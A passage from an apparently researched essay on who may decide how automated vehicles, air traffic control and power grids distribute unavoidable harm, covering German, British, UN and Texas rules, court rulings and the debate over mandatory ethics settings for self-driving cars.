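Nobody can give reasons or hear an appeal in the half-second before a crash, so on the road these requirements have to apply to the rule beforehand and to the record afterwards. A grid operator that rotates outages over several days can hear a complaint in time to change the remaining outages.

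### Fleets, controllers, grids and car makers

| | Robotaxi company | Air traffic authority | Grid operator in Texas | Maker of independent cars that share one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Operating permit, contract with passengers | Statute | Statute and state regulator | Approval of the vehicle |
| Public rules | Few | Published procedures | Published for the total cut, less so for each circuit | Few |
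| Reasons for those harmed | Mostly at the company's discretion | Published accident investigations | Official inquiries after large outages | Mostly through lawsuits |
| Way to contest | Regulators, lawsuits | Consultation with airlines, courts | Regulator and legislature | Lawsuits, one crash at a time |
| Who answers | The company | The state | The regulator and legislature | The maker, if somebody proves a defect |

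A robotaxi company's permit to carry passengers does little to establish whose journey, or whose ambulance, it may hold up. At the San Francisco hearing on the December 2025 power cut, Waymo apologized for the disruption but, according to SFCTA, declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. The city's supervisors could question the company, but state agencies control robotaxi permits in California. Smith describes local officials as "some of the best informed and yet least empowered actors" in the field. He wants Waymo to explain what happened in each incident, including what it doesn't yet know, and to report when it has made the repairs it promises. China's regulators had more leverage after Wuhan because they could halt new licences, but the public there got no fuller explanation.

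Air traffic authorities do better on most of the tests. Airlines helped design the rule that rations landing slots, although nobody asked the passengers. But a controller can turn out to lack valid authority. In the Überlingen collision, which killed 71 people, the Zurich controller was directing aircraft over southern Germany for a Swiss company. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's airline, because air traffic control was a public duty that Germany had never validly transferred to that company. The arrangement had operated for years before the collision, and few people had noticed that it lacked proper authorization. The two sides settled in 2013, before a higher court had ruled.

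In Texas, ERCOT's authority to order power cuts is clear, but people who lost power in the 2021 storm have found it hard to hold ERCOT to account in court. The state's supreme court ruled five to four in June 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which generally prevents people from suing a public body without the state's consent. Accountability has come through politics instead. After the storm, lawmakers let a committee appointed by the state's political leaders choose most of ERCOT's directors.

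The car maker is the hardest case. If a million cars each decide independently but run the same program, whoever wrote the program has chosen how to distribute the harm in all their crashes and has as much power over that choice as a central controller, even though the crashes look like separate accidents.

### Accountability and concentrated power

A central decision seems easier to hold to account because people can question one office and inspect one set of records. How much this helps depends on how many deaths the records cover. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, cars that minimize the number of victims raise pedestrian deaths from 10 a year to 14. A court hearing one of those cases sees a single accident. Even the city's yearly total proves little, because if the true average were still 10, chance alone would produce 14 or more deaths about one year in seven. If ten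 such cities pool their records, they will count about 140 deaths where they expected 100, and chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 years.

The pattern becomes visible when somebody collects the records, and a regulator can do that even if every car decides alone. But central control without open records may leave the public knowing no more than before.

Central control also gives one organization new powers over everyone. The German government put this question, among others, to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of fourteen experts led by a former constitutional judge. Rule 13 of the commission's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) covers central control of all motor vehicles, similar to the systems in rail and air transport. The commission could not tell whether such a system would ever be possible and sensible.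 It calls the system "ethically questionable" to the extent that it can't safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the controls. In its commentary, the commission takes a firmer position, saying that gains in convenience and road safety could not justify the loss of freedom and autonomy. It expresses similar doubts in rule 6 about a law that forces everyone to use fully automated vehicles.

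The two dangers in rule 13, surveillance and manipulation, come from different parts of a central system. Surveillance depends on who holds the information, so a maker whose independent cars upload every journey creates much the same danger as a traffic controller. Manipulation depends on who can give orders or change the program, and removing the controller would end the orders but not the software updates. The experts' worry about concentrated power is sound, but it supports independent cars less than it seems to.

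### What the state may not authorize

In Germany, even parliament cannot authorize some choices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled Frankfurt in a hijacked light aircraft, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people, if nothing else would stop it. Six people who flew often challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that they could bring their case without waiting to become victims, and declared the provision void.

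Their main reason was that the state would be killing innocent passengers and crew as a means of saving others, which treats them as mere objects and violates their right to life and human dignity. Several defences failed:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- That they may have only minutes to live makes no difference, because the constitution protects a life however short it will be. Nobody on the ground could be sure they were doomed anyway.
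- They are not part of the weapon.
- The state must also protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The judges saw no such objection to shooting down an aircraft with only attackers or nobody aboard. The provision was void even for those cases, because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for disaster relief. The constitution also requires the whole federal government to decide in an emergency that affects several German states. The Act would usually have left the decision to a single minister, and the judges held that lack of time did not justify this.

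The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that a car programmed to minimize deaths differed from the case in the ruling. It used the same kind of ex ante reasoning as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, and compared such a program to compulsory vaccination. It required the program to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The city's program fails that condition because it raises the risk for people who only walk. Hardly any program would pass if "equal" means exactly equal. A condition that everyone's risk must fall by some amount would be easier to meet.

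The guidelines themselves contain these rules on unavoidable accidents:

- Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 holds that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, and that nobody can standardize it or program it beyond ethical dispute.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

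Rule 9 comes close to contradicting itself, since a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes injure one person instead of two others. The commentary tries to separate a general policy, which may lower the number of victims, from a decision in an emergency to sacrifice one person for several, but a car carries out its general policy in emergencies. The experts admit that they reached no consensus on cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many will die. A controller that drives both cars A and B faces such a case if both are already bound to crash.

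Rule 8 also has a practical gap. A car with no program for choosing between two people will still do something, perhaps brake in its lane and hit whoever is in front. Leaving the choice out of the program is therefore also a way of distributing harm, and it needs a justification like any other.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany turned part of these guidelines into law in July 2021. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), passed almost unchanged. Under section 1e, paragraph 2, number 2, a self-driving vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that

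(a) aims to avoid and reduce damage;

(b) takes account of the importance of different legal interests, such as life and property, when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority; and

(c) does not weigh people further by personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

Part (c) would rule out the crash program by Evans and colleagues if it ranked people by age, as in their example. It leaves open whether a car may favour its own passengers, or hit one person to save five. The original text of the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving had the same ban on personal characteristics, and it settled the question about passengers by requiring that the protection of people outside the vehicle not rank below the protection of people inside. Neither text settles whether a car may hit one person to save five, so the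 manufacturer may have to decide that.

Number 5 of the same paragraph limits what a centre can do. A human supervisor may direct a manoeuvre remotely, but the vehicle must check it. If the manoeuvre would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition instead. Suppose a supervisor told car B to scrape the barrier so that car A could get past the fallen load. If B's passengers count as people in traffic, B would have to refuse, even though A would then have a much worse crash. German law therefore requires vehicles to reject a centre's orders to harm one party in order to spare another.

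(The rule covers orders from a human supervisor, who couldn't act within half a second anyway. A controller that sent every car a path several times a second would need a different law.)

Section 1g helps with accountability. When an accident or near miss occurs, the vehicle's keeper must store its speed, position, software version and any commands received from outside, and must give these data to the authorities if they need them for their work. An investigator could then see whether the choice came from the car or the centre. Parliament can also revise the rules, and the consolidated text of the Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), lists an amendment as recent as 12 May 2026.

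### British and international rules

Britain has so far set out general principles instead. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation that opened in June, proposes ten for judging whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough for the roads. It closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Under principle 3, a vehicle should act in time to "avoid or minimise harm". Under principle 6, it should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under principle 7, it should behave safely towards everyone, especially those most at risk in a collision.

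None of the ten draft principles tells a manufacturer how to choose between people when somebody will be hurt. Principle 6 comes closest, but it depends heavily on the word "disproportionate". Elsewhere the consultation explains that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. The city's program would fail that test, but it might still pass Principle 6 if the transport secretary decided that four extra deaths in a million were not disproportionate when total deaths fell by a fifth.

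The British system does well on authorization. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, any member of the public could respond to the consultation, and a minister must report every year on how the vehicles perform. The system does less well on giving reasons. The government considered a principle on explainability but left it out because it believed other parts of the rules would cover explainability better.

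The UN's regulation on automated driving, which the consultation expects to take effect in early 2027, requires systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a sensible standard for avoiding crashes, but it gives little guidance on how to distribute harm when a crash is unavoidable. People judge a careful driver's split-second reaction leniently because it was a reflex, whereas engineers write a program months in advance. The German experts made a similar point in rule 8. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but perhaps not culpably, and because that judgement is made afterwards about one individual, it can't easily become an instruction for every car.

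### Who sets a car's aim

TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with Christoph Lütge, one of the German experts, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Someone still has to decide what the programmers write, and the main candidates are the owner, the manufacturer and the legislature.

Manufacturers have an incentive to favour their customers. In October 2016 the magazine *Car and Driver* quoted a Mercedes-Benz safety manager as saying that the company's future cars would put their occupants first. After the public reaction, the company said that the magazine had quoted him out of context and that neither programmers nor machines had the right to weigh human lives. No law at the time required the company to disclose whom its cars would protect first.

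Customers would probably reward a policy of protecting passengers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan report six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When only one pedestrian could be saved, approval of the sacrifice fell to 23%. Another survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths.

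Respondents were also reluctant to let the government settle the matter. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the law required it to minimize deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that such a law could cost lives by delaying the adoption of safer cars. The respondents had never ridden in a driverless car and were imagining a certain death, so their answers don't predict sales very well. The warning is also weaker for robotaxis, since passengers don't choose the car's program when they choose a ride.

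Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that the law should impose one setting on everyone, and that this is in the interest even of selfish owners. If each owner could choose, they expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose an owner's own car exposes them to a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million if it is impartial and 8 if it is self-protective. Other people's cars add 10 if they are impartial and 16 if they protect only their own passengers. The owner's total risk, in deaths per million, is then:

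| | Other cars impartial | Other cars self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car impartial | 20 | 26 |
| Owner's car self-protective | 18 | 24 |

A self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by 2, whatever other owners choose. But if everyone chooses one, each owner faces a risk of 24, compared with 20 if everyone chooses an impartial car. A law requiring impartial cars would make every owner safer, which no owner could achieve alone.

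The argument depends on the numbers. If self-protective cars added only 1 to everyone else's risk instead of 6, the total would be 19 when all cars were self-protective, and the dilemma would disappear. The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues give Gogoll and Müller some support, since a car that counted everyone's risk usually reduced other road users' risk by more than it raised its own. Even a large gain would show only that some common rule is better than free choice, not that the rule should minimize total risk or that a manufacturer may write it.

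The case for a personal setting starts from autonomy. The philosopher Jason Millar compares the manufacturer to a doctor, who may not choose a patient's end-of-life treatment without asking. On this view, the owner should decide whether the car sacrifices its owner. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor have proposed an "ethical knob" that runs from full altruism through impartiality to full egoism. The knob would also make clear who had chosen the car's aim.

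The comparison with medicine works only for risks that owners take on themselves. A patient who refuses treatment doesn't endanger other patients, but an owner who sets the car to put its occupants first endangers pedestrians. The law could limit how far owners may favor themselves and let them choose any more generous setting. But a generous setting also puts children and guests in the car at risk, and they may not have agreed to it.

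The German guidelines also count against a strict mandatory setting. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving says the state may not oblige drivers to give up their lives for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. A mandatory setting is easier to defend when it spreads small risks than when it sacrifices a car's occupant. On balance, Gogoll and Müller have the better case, for a mandatory setting, wherever one person's choice puts others at risk, which is nearly everywhere on a public road. The legislature is best placed to choose the setting because pedestrians can vote for its members but have no say in what a car maker or owner chooses.

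### Designing traffic for human control

A law can set the aim, but people also need some control over how the machines pursue it. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, start from three ways to coordinate automated cars with people, and find that each has a cost:

- Cars could imitate human drivers, for example by exceeding the speed limit where everyone else does. But then designers decide which laws to bend, and they lack a legislator's authority.
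- People could adapt to the cars, with speed limiters for drivers and perhaps wearable devices that buzz to warn pedestrians. This restricts the freedom of people who never chose to share the road with automated cars.
- Drivers could take over when things get difficult, but they may not be paying attention or have time to react.

As an alternative, the researchers propose designing the whole traffic system for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. The first condition, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the values behind a traffic law. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand it and accept moral responsibility for what it does. That person needn't operate the controls, so an engineer or a legislator can have meaningful control over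 a car that brakes in half a second. Watching a screen may not give a person any such control.

On this view, Waymo's remote checks gave people too little control during the power cut, because the answers came too late to keep the roads clear. A central controller or a fleet of independent cars could meet both conditions if the objective function followed a public rule and a named official was accountable for the weights.

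Meaningful control makes it possible to find out who is responsible, but it doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track or give anyone the right to decide. A company that faithfully programmed its fleet to put paying passengers first, and named the manager responsible, would seem to satisfy both conditions for meaningful control, yet pedestrians could still object that nobody had asked them. Mecacci and colleagues partly recognize this when they call manufacturers' decisions illegitimate if those decisions don't follow the interests and ideas of ordinary people.

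### Who loses power first

Electricity law has a longer history of rules on who should be spared. In Texas, a household can register as a critical care customer if a doctor certifies that someone there needs an electric medical device to stay alive. Registration gives some protection against disconnection over unpaid bills, but it doesn't guarantee supply in an emergency, and the state tells these customers to arrange their own backup. Officials can use the register to identify people an outage would endanger, but a utility that can only switch off whole circuits may be unable to spare them.

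Places also differ in how much they tell people before cutting power. Under Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code, households can look up their outage group by postcode, and planned outages rotate in three-hour periods. Texans mostly had no such timetable in 2021, when some districts went without power for days. A published timetable lets people prepare and see whether the same districts always lose power first, though it doesn't make the distribution of outages fair.

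Texas went further and chose by law a class of customers that can be cut off during load shedding. Senate Bill 6, in force since 20 June 2025, applies to users of 75 megawatts or more, many of which are data centres. Those that connect to the grid after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when ERCOT orders load shedding, with exceptions for critical facilities. The law also provides for large users to switch to their own backup generators in an emergency. It leaves many details to the state's Public Utility Commission, which opened several rule-making projects in 2025 to settle them.

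The law does well on most of the tests. Elected lawmakers chose the rule, they published it before the next emergency, and data centre companies could argue against it. Households whose circuits are cut first have rarely had that chance. The law may well reduce the total harm too. If a megawatt supplies about 200 homes at times of high demand, cutting off one 75-megawatt data centre spares 15,000 homes, and the data centre may have generators that keep it running.

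It also gives considerable weight to prior claim, since large users that connected earlier don't have to install the switch. Size is only a rough guide to harm, but anyone can check whether a customer uses 75 megawatts. Measuring the harm an outage would do to each customer is slow and encourages exaggeration. Such a clear rule will sometimes lead to bad choices. A data centre that handles hospital records could lose power before a shopping centre too small for the law to cover, unless someone has registered the data centre as critical.
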